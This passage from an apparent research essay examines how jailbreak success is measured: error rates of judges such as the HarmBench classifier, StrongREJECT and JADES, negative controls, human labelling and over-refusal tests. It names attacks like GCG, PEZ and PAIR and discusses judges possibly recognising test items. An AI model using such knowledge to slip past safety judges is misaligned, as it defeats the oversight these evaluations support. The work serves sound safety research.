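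Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, studied attacked models that invent their answers. Some answers get facts wrong or contain code that doesn't run, while others go off topic or argue against the request. Experts reviewed 200 responses and judged 110 harmless. A word list passed 55 of those, and the HarmBench classifier passed 40.

The classifier's false positive rate was therefore 36% on these responses, compared with 16% in Gao's sample and 2% on the unrelated harmless texts in its developers' test. Correcting with the 2% figure would usually leave the estimated success rate on responses like these far too high.

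Mei and colleagues added more checks after the classifier. Their system tests whether a response is coherent, runs any code in an isolated environment, and compares technical answers with reference answers written by experts. These checks cut false positives from 40 to 11, while the true successes it recognised fell only from 70 to 68 out of 90. Half of the reviewed responses came from a dataset they had built to suit their checks, so the improvement may be smaller on other datasets.

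The extra checks can also change which attack looks stronger. On the target model Vicuna, the HarmBench classifier gave the PEZ attack an ASR of 65% and PAIR 50%. With the full system, PEZ fell to 23% and PAIR to 28%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* provides many more false successes of this sort. Its researchers sent harmful requests to four open models, plainly and under four attacks, and kept only the responses that a fine-tuned version of the StrongREJECT judge had marked as successes. People then scored 6,642 of these responses from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful.

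The paper reports 1,437 harmful responses and 5,205 harmless ones, but it gives the percentages as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, which reverses them. The counts are probably right, because the paper also says that the number of responses falls with each step up the scale. If only 1,437 responses had received the harmless scores of 1 or 2, at most 718 could have scored 2, and each of the three higher scores could have had no more than that. Those three scores would then total at most 2,154 responses, well short of 5,205.

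If the counts are right, about 78% of the successes that the StrongREJECT judge reported in this sample were false. This isn't the judge's usual error rate, partly because one of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request. The human labelers were lenient, though. They counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. Under a criterion that required working instructions, like the one Mei and colleagues use, even more of the reported successes would be false.

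Some of these false successes did not sound harmful. Since the counts fall with each step up the scale, at least half of the 5,205 harmless responses must have received the lowest score, which the paper defines as an explicit refusal. The scale has no separate score for garbled text, so some of these responses may have been nonsense. Simpler controls, such as refusals that name the topic, might have exposed some of these errors.

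The researchers also ran four other judges on a balanced subset of 2,746 responses, but they did little better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier was right on 90.1% of Gao's sample, but on as few as 45% of responses in one group here. Most of this gap probably arises because every response in the subset had already passed one judge, which excluded the many plain refusals that judges usually get right.

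Researchers can use failures like these to build harder controls. *A Coin Flip for Safety* provides 971 labelled responses on which at most one of the four judges was right. These include both successes and failures, so they could serve as positive and negative controls. For a new attack, researchers could have people label some of its failures and add those to the control set.

The paper also recommends collecting several reported successes for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each reported success independently has a 22% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is 71% with five and 92% with ten. But this doesn't help with a request on which every reported success is false.

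### Errors tied to particular requests and topics

Such requests seem to exist. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of attacks that make many attempts, took 400 harmful requests, varied each in 100 ways and collected 300 responses to each variation from a small Qwen model. On the 20 requests that the model resisted most, nearly all the successes that the judge, Granite Guardian, reported were false. The judge wrongly counted about 1.4% of the responses to these requests as successes, or roughly 420 of the 30,000 responses per request.

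At an FPR of 1.4%, 50 independent attempts per request would produce at least one false success on about half of these requests. The model would then appear to fail on the requests it handles best. A matched harmless control might not reveal these errors, because it leaves out whatever in the harmful request misled the judge. Even if some controls did reveal them, an average over all 400 requests could hide errors concentrated in 20 of them.

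Judges can also be less accurate across a whole topic. In Timm and colleagues' validation, the judge's false positive rate was 7.6% for chemical weapons and below 3% in every other field. A control about letters or scrapbooks wouldn't predict the higher rate, and neither would a dangerous-sounding control about software.

Some kinds of failure have no harmless counterpart. Bin Safi describes responses that answer the opposite of a harmful request, such as explaining how to protect card data when the user asked how to steal it. Nobody would expect a model to answer the opposite of a request for a promotion letter, so a control set built from harmless requests will contain few such responses. Under some criteria, they can change results considerably. When Bin Safi counted them as evasions instead of refusals, one judge's non-refusal rate rose by 8.9 percentage points.

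Researchers can reduce this problem by writing controls for each dangerous topic and reporting the control rate for each topic separately. A chemistry control could be a guide to hazards and precautions, paired with a harmful request about the same substances. For requests that the target model nearly always refuses, reading every reported success may be simplest. There shouldn't be many when each request gets only a few attempts, and many of them are likely to be false.

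### Requests and criteria that are wrong from the start

Negative controls test the judge, not the list of harmful requests. If the list includes requests that a model may properly answer, the ASR will be too high even if the judge handles every control correctly.

The clearest example of what negative controls miss is the set of 160 requests by Chu and colleagues, ten for each of 16 restricted uses. They reported that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded for more than 80% of the requests about political activities. But Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of those ten requests.

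Most of the other requests were too vague. Several asked whether the model could do something, without naming a candidate or a campaign. OpenAI's policy covered campaign materials aimed at specific groups, but Llama 3 answered a request for persuasive phone scripts with a generic template that had blanks for the caller's name and the office. When another request asked for campaign materials for various groups, Llama 3 assumed the user meant marketing and asked for more details. It refused the one request that clearly violated the policy.

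If a model answered all ten requests, a judge that checks for compliance would report an ASR of 100%. The true success rate would be 10% if only the clear violation counts, or 80% if the seven borderline requests count too. A benign control wouldn't reveal this error. The judge might correctly reject every answer about scrapbooks but still accept the phone script, because the judge's instructions present the request for the script as harmful.

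A list of test requests can also include some that nobody can answer. Souly and colleagues found one request that asks whether the user has cancer but doesn't describe any symptoms, and another that asks for classified information about nuclear weapons. A true success is impossible on the first and very unlikely on the second. Any reported success on such a request is almost certainly false, just as it would be on a negative control, but a study that uses the list counts it in the ASR.

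Running the requests without an attack can help find the harmless ones, since models usually answer them. Souly and colleagues kept only requests that several major providers prohibit and that their latest models refused. Bin Safi also used only requests that the target model refused when sent without an attack. This test isn't enough on its own, because models refuse some harmless requests too. Policies also change. For example, Souly and colleagues mention that OpenAI had recently lifted its ban on military uses. Researchers should therefore check each request against a specific, dated policy and report the borderline ones separately.

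Even after this screening, the choice of list can affect the result. Bin Safi took requests from two published lists and used the same attacks, target model and judge for both. The model responded without refusing 58.1% of the time on one list and 42.8% on the other. Adjusting for topic reduced the gap to 11.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to 25.0, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain.

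A study's success criterion can also be wrong, and controls can't show this because researchers use the criterion to decide which responses are failures. In Bin Safi's study, three decisions made after the first round of judging, including the one about opposite answers, raised one judge's non-refusal rate from 42.3% to 58.7% on the same responses. Its compliance rate rose only from 21.8% to 22.0%. A study that defines success as "did not refuse" would therefore be much more sensitive to these decisions than one that requires harmful help.

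Current models also disagree about what counts as harmful. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), five models from different companies judged the same 6,840 attempts. Four called between 58.3% and 66.5% harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash called 20.0% harmful. Control rates near zero for all five wouldn't explain this gap. Gemini might be missing real harm, or the other four might be accepting failed attempts that sound harmful. Labelled successes and failures from the same attacks could help distinguish these explanations, but researchers would first have to decide how much harm a success requires.

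### Judges that recognise a control

Negative controls are only useful if the judge treats them like any other response. A judge might make fewer errors on controls because some feature distinguishes them from other responses. For example, a judge model may have been trained on a public set such as XSTest, or it may have learned that harmless requests in a safety evaluation usually call for a verdict of "safe".

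No published study seems to have tested whether jailbreak judges do this, but the design of *Context Over Content* (2026) could be adapted to do so. That paper tests whether judges change their verdicts when told what will happen to the model they are evaluating. The responses stay the same, and only the sentence about consequences in the judge's instructions changes. Some of the responses are clearly safe, such as refusals that give no harmful information, so the correct verdict is known.

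Researchers could run the judge twice on the same mixture of controls and real responses, with instructions that mention in only one run that some items are tests with known answers. If the control rate was lower in that run while the verdicts on real responses stayed about the same, the judge would probably be picking out the controls. If nothing changed, that would be weaker evidence that it wasn't picking them out, because it might have been treating the controls differently in both runs.

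If researchers wrote new controls for each study and kept them private until the judging was over, the judge would at least not have seen them in training. Pairing each control response with a harmful request hides the harmless request, though a judge may still notice that the response doesn't fit. The hardest controls to recognise are real failed attempts that people have already labelled, because they come from the same requests and attacks as everything else the judge sees. If the judge's false positive rate on these attempts is well above its rate on the harmless controls, the harmless-control rate is too low to use for that attack, whether the judge recognised those controls or just found them easier.

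## How the check compares with current practice

Jailbreak studies rarely include harmless control prompts, but researchers check their judges in other ways. They label a sample of responses by hand, compare several judges, or count how often a judge uses each label. Many also run over-refusal tests, which use much the same prompts as harmless controls but measure how often the model refuses rather than how often the judge is wrong.

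### What published studies say about their judges

The most complete review of current practice is by Wan and colleagues, who searched the main language, computing and machine learning venues in June 2025 and reviewed 76 papers. Sixty-six of the papers reported an ASR, but few defined harm themselves. Twenty-three took a definition from earlier work, and 18 left it to the judge model, so the judge's training data or prompt determined what counted as a success. Wan and colleagues did not count how many papers had checked a software judge against human judgments, and their search may have missed preprints and industry reports.

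Other surveys are similarly critical. Huang, Wang and colleagues (*GuidedBench*, 2026) examined 37 jailbreak studies and found that their evaluations lacked criteria specific to each request. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, 2025) note that some papers don't describe how responses were judged.

These choices also matter outside academic papers. Security teams use automated scanners that send attack prompts to a model and report an ASR, and *When Scanners Lie* (2026) notes that this number influences which models companies deploy. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) adds that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before a release, and that regulators have begun to treat them as their main evidence.

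### Eight judges on the same responses

Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by giving the same responses to eight judges from the papers they had reviewed. The responses came from Llama-2 and Llama-3 under two attacks. One of these, GCG, appends a computer-optimised string to the request. For the GCG responses, they had human labels of 48 successes and 992 failures. The error rates below follow from their published counts. Kappa measures agreement with the human labels beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

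| Judge | False successes | FPR | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 27 | 2.7% | 85.4% | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20 | 2.0% | 93.8% | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 0.6% | 56.3% | 0.65 |
| OpenAI moderation filter | 45 | 4.5% | 27.1% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no stated criteria | 16 | 1.6% | 66.7% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no stated criteria | 12 | 1.2% | 79.2% | 0.76 |
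| GPT-4o, scale, stated criteria | 24 | 2.4% | 85.4% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, stated criteria | 8 | 0.8% | 81.3% | 0.81 |

The moderation filter did worst on every measure. It reads the response without the request, which helps explain why it flagged so many refusals that mention bombs. Of its 35 misses, 23 were answers to requests for misinformation, a category the filter doesn't have.

Wan and colleagues left a ninth judge out of the comparison. ToxiGuardrail, a classifier for toxic language, flagged only three responses, and none of them was a true success. It still matched the human labels on 989 of the 1,040 responses (95.1%), while the moderation filter, which found 13 successes, matched them on 92.3%. A researcher who reported only percentage agreement would therefore have preferred ToxiGuardrail to the filter. Kappa would prevent this mistake, since ToxiGuardrail's is about zero,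 but negative controls would not, because its FPR of 0.3% is the lowest of the nine judges.

The ASR also depends on which scores count as successes. Wan and colleagues got an ASR of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more on the first GPT-4o scale, and 1.3% when they counted only the top score of 5, as some papers do.

Even so, all eight judges agreed on the study's largest difference. They all rated the other attack, which disables the part of a model's internal activity associated with refusing, as more successful than GCG by at least 58 percentage points on both models. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning has often made progress with flawed metrics, and that a small, noisy test can be enough when an effect is large. Checking the judge matters most when the reported differences are small, as in the comparison of Llama-2 with Llama-3 under GCG.

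### Six judges built for jailbreaks

Mu compared six judges designed for jailbreak research on two sets of human-labelled responses. Five rely on a general-purpose model, and Mu ran them all on the same version of Qwen3.8-27B, one without safety training, so that they wouldn't refuse to read harmful text.

The best of the six was JADES, which breaks a harmful request into weighted sub-questions, finds the sentences that address each one, and scores them separately. Its FPR was 5.8% on a set of 400 responses that included refusals. On the harder set, 330 responses without explicit refusals, Mu's published scores give these error rates:

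| Judge | False successes among 257 failures | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 10 | 3.9% | 91.8% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 15 | 5.8% | 89.0% |
| JailbreakBench prompt | 30 | 11.7% | 75.3% |

JADES made fewer errors of both kinds, so it was not just a stricter judge. Mu suggests that the structures of JADES and the rubric help because neither requires a single overall verdict. Each set of responses came from a paper that also introduced one of the six judges, which could have favoured that judge. But JADES also did best on the harder set, which came from the paper that introduced JailMeter, a competing judge.

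A judge's published error rate may not hold once somebody changes the model that runs it. The scores from JailMeter's developers on those 330 responses imply an accuracy of about 97%. Mu tested JailMeter on the same responses with a different underlying model, and it finished behind JADES, StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier, which presumably puts its accuracy below 93%.

The wording of the judge prompt can matter as much as the model. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 versions of a judge prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.6, using responses from six target models to the 400 HarmBench requests. The measured rate of harmful responses varied by up to 24.2 percentage points across all versions, and by up to 20.1 points when the prompt was reworded with its structure and framing unchanged. The effect ranged from zero for harassment to 39.6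 points for copyright.

### Labelling a sample of responses

The most direct check is to have people label some of the responses and compare their labels with the judge's. Beyer and colleagues recommend this check for every new attack or defence, for example on 100 responses, because a new method can produce text unlike any the judge has been given before.

The value of 100 labels depends on how often the attack works. If it truly succeeds 5% of the time, a random sample will contain about 95 failures and five successes. The failures are enough for a rough estimate of the FPR, but five successes are too few to estimate recall well. Even if the judge finds all five, its recall could be as low as 55%.

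Researchers can learn more from the same amount of labeling by choosing which responses to label, as long as they weight the results afterwards. Suppose a judge accepts 100 of 1,000 responses and rejects 900, and people label 50 from each group. Ten of the labeled accepted responses are failures, and one of the labeled rejected responses is a success. In the sample, the judge wrongly passed 10 of 59 failures, or 17%. But the sample contains half of the accepted responses and only an eighteenth of the rejected ones. Weighting the results to represent all 1,000 responses shows that the judge wrongly passed an estimated 20 of 902 failures, an FPR of 2.2%.

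*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of image-based attacks, did this well. An annotator labelled 250 responses across four experimental conditions, with extra ones from near the judge's threshold, and the researchers weighted the results back to the full data. They wanted to know whether the judge's errors varied with the condition, which a negative control also tests. Replacing the judge's labels with the human ones moved the ASR by +7.2, +1.6, −3.4 and +3.4 percentage points in the four conditions. None of the main rankings changed, but the first and third shifts differ by 10.6 points, which could have reversed a smaller gap between those two conditions. The shifts are also uncertain, because each condition had only about 60 labels.

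*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) checked its automated grader mostly on the hardest cases. One annotator labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader had scored each response five times, and on 538 of them its scores had split or it had abstained. Measured against the annotator's labels, the grader had a precision of 85% and a recall of 69%. The same counts give an FPR of 48%, because the grader wrongly passed 60 of 124 failures. Without weighting, that figure can't be used to estimate the grader's usual FPR, and the paper says that its results describe only the sample.

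Labelled samples also contain errors. Beyer and colleagues note that human judges may produce false positives. Wan and colleagues found that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Most of the samples described here had only one annotator, but three experts voted on each of the 100 labels in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*.

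Many studies validate a judge once and then use it for everything. Drawing on thousands of human labels, *A Coin Flip for Safety* argues that this validation misses differences in target models' styles, distortions that attacks cause, and variation in how ambiguous topics are.

### Comparing judges with each other

Running a second judge costs much less than hiring annotators, so it can cover far more responses. Beyer and colleagues ran two common judges, the HarmBench classifier and a fine-tuned StrongREJECT model, on 5,269,564 responses. The two judges' success rates differed by up to 25 percentage points for individual attacks and up to 24 for individual models. The gap varied even among four models derived from Mistral 7B. At least one judge must therefore treat some models' responses differently from others', either through error or because its criterion fits them differently.

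Comparing two judges doesn't show which one is wrong. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for testing models that handle text, images and sound, chose its judge by comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 on 190 responses, and the two agreed on 83.7%. GPT-4o called 23 responses compliant and GPT-5.2 only nine. In all 14 disagreements about success, GPT-4o was the judge that called the response compliant. The researchers chose GPT-5.2 partly because it was more conservative and partly because GPT-4o was also the attacker and one of the targets. Independence is a good reason to prefer a judge, but conservatism isn't, since GPT-5.2 might have missed 14 real successes. Negative controls would show whether GPT-4o tends to report false successes, and positive controls would show whether GPT-5.2 tends to miss real ones.

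*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, compared its judges with human labels. Its GPT judge had a much lower false positive rate than the other judge but agreed less with the human labels, which suggests that it was missing successful attacks. Two newer judges differed by about 30 percentage points on two of the target models.

Judges can also show large relative disagreements when successes are rare. *Escaping Alignment* used two judges on the same 12 million responses from a small Qwen model, and one labeled 4.4% of them unsafe while the other labeled 0.3%. Under the stricter judge, two of the 400 requests never produced an unsafe response in 30,000 attempts. When both judges had to agree on a success, the number of requests without one rose to 23.

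Some researchers use a panel and require most of its members to agree. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* first had a single judge pick out candidate successes, then confirmed a jailbreak only if at least four of five models from different companies rated the response as harmful. If each panel member had an FPR of 5% and a recall of 80%, and their errors were independent, the panel's error rates would be:

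FPR = 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.003%

recall = 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 74%

The panel would nearly eliminate false successes and lose only six points of recall. But if all five members made the same mistakes, the FPR would stay at 5%. Judges trained on similar data probably share some mistakes, so the real FPR should fall between zero and 5%. A panel can also fail when one member barely distinguishes real successes from false ones. In an earlier version of the study, with three judges, one judge confirmed 99% to 100% of the candidates, so the rule effectively required only one vote from the other two.

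Some evidence suggests that judges share mistakes. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that juries of several models were more robust than single judges and closer to human opinion, but even their best juries reacted to surface features such as apologies. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the annotator disagreed with the grader on 17 of 80 responses where all five of its scores had matched. Those five scores came from one grader, so the result is better evidence about repeated grading than about panels of different models. According to the paper, agreement between two automated graders is weaker evidence than agreement with a person.

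Agreement between judges also doesn't show that their criterion is a good one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of defining a response as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus". Judges who applied that definition could agree perfectly.

Negative controls can test either a single judge or a panel. Researchers would send the control responses through the panel and count how many get four votes. This would measure the panel's shared errors on those responses without assuming that the judges err independently.

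### Why over-refusal tests don't check the judge

An over-refusal test measures how often a model refuses harmless requests. Researchers use it mainly to catch crude defences such as refusing everything, which gives a model an ASR of zero but makes it useless. For this reason, Beyer and colleagues want researchers to report over-refusal alongside safety, and they complain that many papers on defences leave it out.

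The prompts can be identical to those in a benign control. The difference lies in what researchers count. Suppose they put 100 harmless requests through an attack and get these results:

| | Judge: successful jailbreak | Judge: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model answers** | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| **Model refuses** | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| **Total** | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The over-refusal rate is 20% (right-hand column), and the control rate is 12% (bottom row). A better judge might lower the control rate to 1%, but the target model will still have refused the same 20 requests. Switching to a target model that refuses less will lower the over-refusal rate but may raise the control rate, because the judge will have more answers to misread.

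An over-refusal test usually uses its own judge, so a study can have excellent over-refusal results and still have a badly inflated attack success rate (ASR).

A study that runs over-refusal tests already has some of the responses it needs for a negative control. The researchers can give these stored responses to the judge that scores the attacks, which takes one judge call per response. Most over-refusal tests send the prompts without an attack, so the scores show how the judge rates ordinary harmless answers. To measure the attack's effect, the researchers also need to send the same prompts with the attack.

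Existing over-refusal sets vary in quality. Beyer and colleagues contrast a plainly harmless prompt, which asks how to stab a balloon to make it pop, with one that asks for an email resembling a phishing attempt, supposedly to learn the warning signs. A model that refuses the second prompt may be following its developer's rules, and a judge that flags an email written in response may be right. Beyer and colleagues prefer XSTest's unambiguous prompts but find the set too small, and they point to the larger CoCoNot, which has 1,306 similar examples.

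### Five checks compared

The table covers the case where researchers apply each check to the responses from a particular attack and target model. Bin Safi proposes counting the responses under each label, a check that exposed a judge that never used the label "compliance".

| Check | Main cost | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels on a sample | Skilled readers, who have to read harmful text | False and missed successes | Rare errors, and claims the readers can't verify |
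| Agreement between judges | Extra judge calls | Errors that only some judges make | Shared errors; it doesn't show which judge is right |
| Counts per label | Almost nothing | A judge that hardly ever uses a label | Wrong verdicts in plausible proportions |
| Over-refusal test | One response per harmless prompt | Refusals of harmless requests by the target model | All errors by the judge that scores the attacks |
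| Negative controls | Running the attack again on harmless prompts, and reading what the judge flags | False successes caused by the form of the responses, or by a judge that ignores harm | Missed successes, and false ones that depend on dangerous content |

The compute needed for negative controls depends heavily on the attack. An attack that wraps the request in a fixed template needs only one more response per control. By Beyer and colleagues' count, GCG with its usual settings needs 256,000 forward passes through the model for every prompt, so 100 controls would take 25.6 million. Labelling 100 existing responses takes no extra generation. Researchers could run GCG controls with much less compute by attaching the strings already found for the harmful requests to the harmless ones, but this would miss any effect the search itself has on the responses.

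The right check also depends on whether a study reports successes or a lack of them. Kaur calculates that if a procedure produces a false finding with probability ε, a reproducible finding raises the odds that the model can produce the harmful output by a factor of 1/ε. The odds rise 50-fold when ε is 2%, but only fivefold when it is 20%. A negative control can estimate ε if the control responses resemble the real failures.

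For a result of zero successes, the judge's recall matters more. Kaur gives a formula for the number of prompts, n, that a clean result needs:

n ≥ ln τ ÷ ln[(1 − pᵤ) ÷ (1 − pₛ)]

Here pᵤ is the harm rate of an unsafe model, pₛ is the rate of an acceptable one, and τ is the factor by which the odds of "unsafe" should fall. To cut those odds to a tenth when the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a study needs 458 clean prompts. If the judge misses half of all harmful responses, the measured rates fall to 0.5% and 0.25%, and the study needs 918. Positive controls or labelled successes are therefore more useful than negative controls for supporting a claim that a model is safe.

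### The case for labels alone

A sceptic could argue that a study with good human labels doesn't need negative controls. The labels come from the attack's real responses, so nobody has to assume that an answer about scrapbooks resembles a failed attempt to get a weapon recipe. They reveal missed successes as well as false ones, and they show how often errors actually occur. The StrongREJECT rubric would probably count nearly every full answer to a harmless request as a success, but its false positive rate on the failed harmful requests in Mu's harder set was only 5.8%. A labelled sample is clearly the better way to measure the error rate in a particular study.

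One practical advantage of controls, though, is that most of the text is harmless. *Who Judges the Judges?* let only designated safety reviewers inspect its material, because transformed prompts and responses can contain harmful content. More people can recheck answers about scrapbooks and promotion letters, and researchers can publish them, although they may still have to withhold the attack prompts.

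Controls also need less expertise. Someone has to know some chemistry to say whether a recipe for a toxic gas would work, but almost anyone can see that a promotion letter is harmless. Researchers know the correct verdict before the target model answers, so it is harder to adjust a label to suit a result. Gao points out that an author who hopes for a strong result could change the reported number just by influencing the judge.

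The main advantage of negative controls is probably that they are easier to repeat than human labelling. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), which tests judges that compare pairs of answers, treats a judge as a combination of model version, chat template, rubric, decoding settings, output parser and serving software, and counts a change to any of these as a new judge. Zhang's results suggest that this strictness is justified. When only the judge changes, existing labels are easy to reuse, because the new judge can score the same responses. But when the attack or the target model changes, people have to label the new responses. Labelling 100 responses for each of eight attacks on three models would take 2,400 labels, and each additional target model would take 800 more. Controls for a new model need no labelling in advance, though people still have to read the responses that the judge flags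 and a sample of the rest.

Given these advantages, researchers could run controls on all 24 combinations and label more responses from those with high control rates. They should still label some responses from every combination, because a low control rate doesn't rule out errors caused by dangerous content. If a study can run only one check and tests only a few attacks, labelling real responses is the better choice.

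Nobody seems to have tested whether control rates predict the errors found with labelled responses. Wan and colleagues have released data that would make a test fairly easy. Researchers could attach GCG strings to harmless requests, send them to the same two Llama models, and have the same eight judges score the responses. They could then check whether the judges with high control rates also have high FPRs on the 992 labelled failures. Scrapbook requests would probably rank the judges poorly, because the word list would flag most of the answers and the moderation filter hardly any, although the filter has the higher FPR on the real failures. Refusals that name a dangerous topic should predict the filter's FPR better, since they resemble most of the responses it is known to have misjudged.
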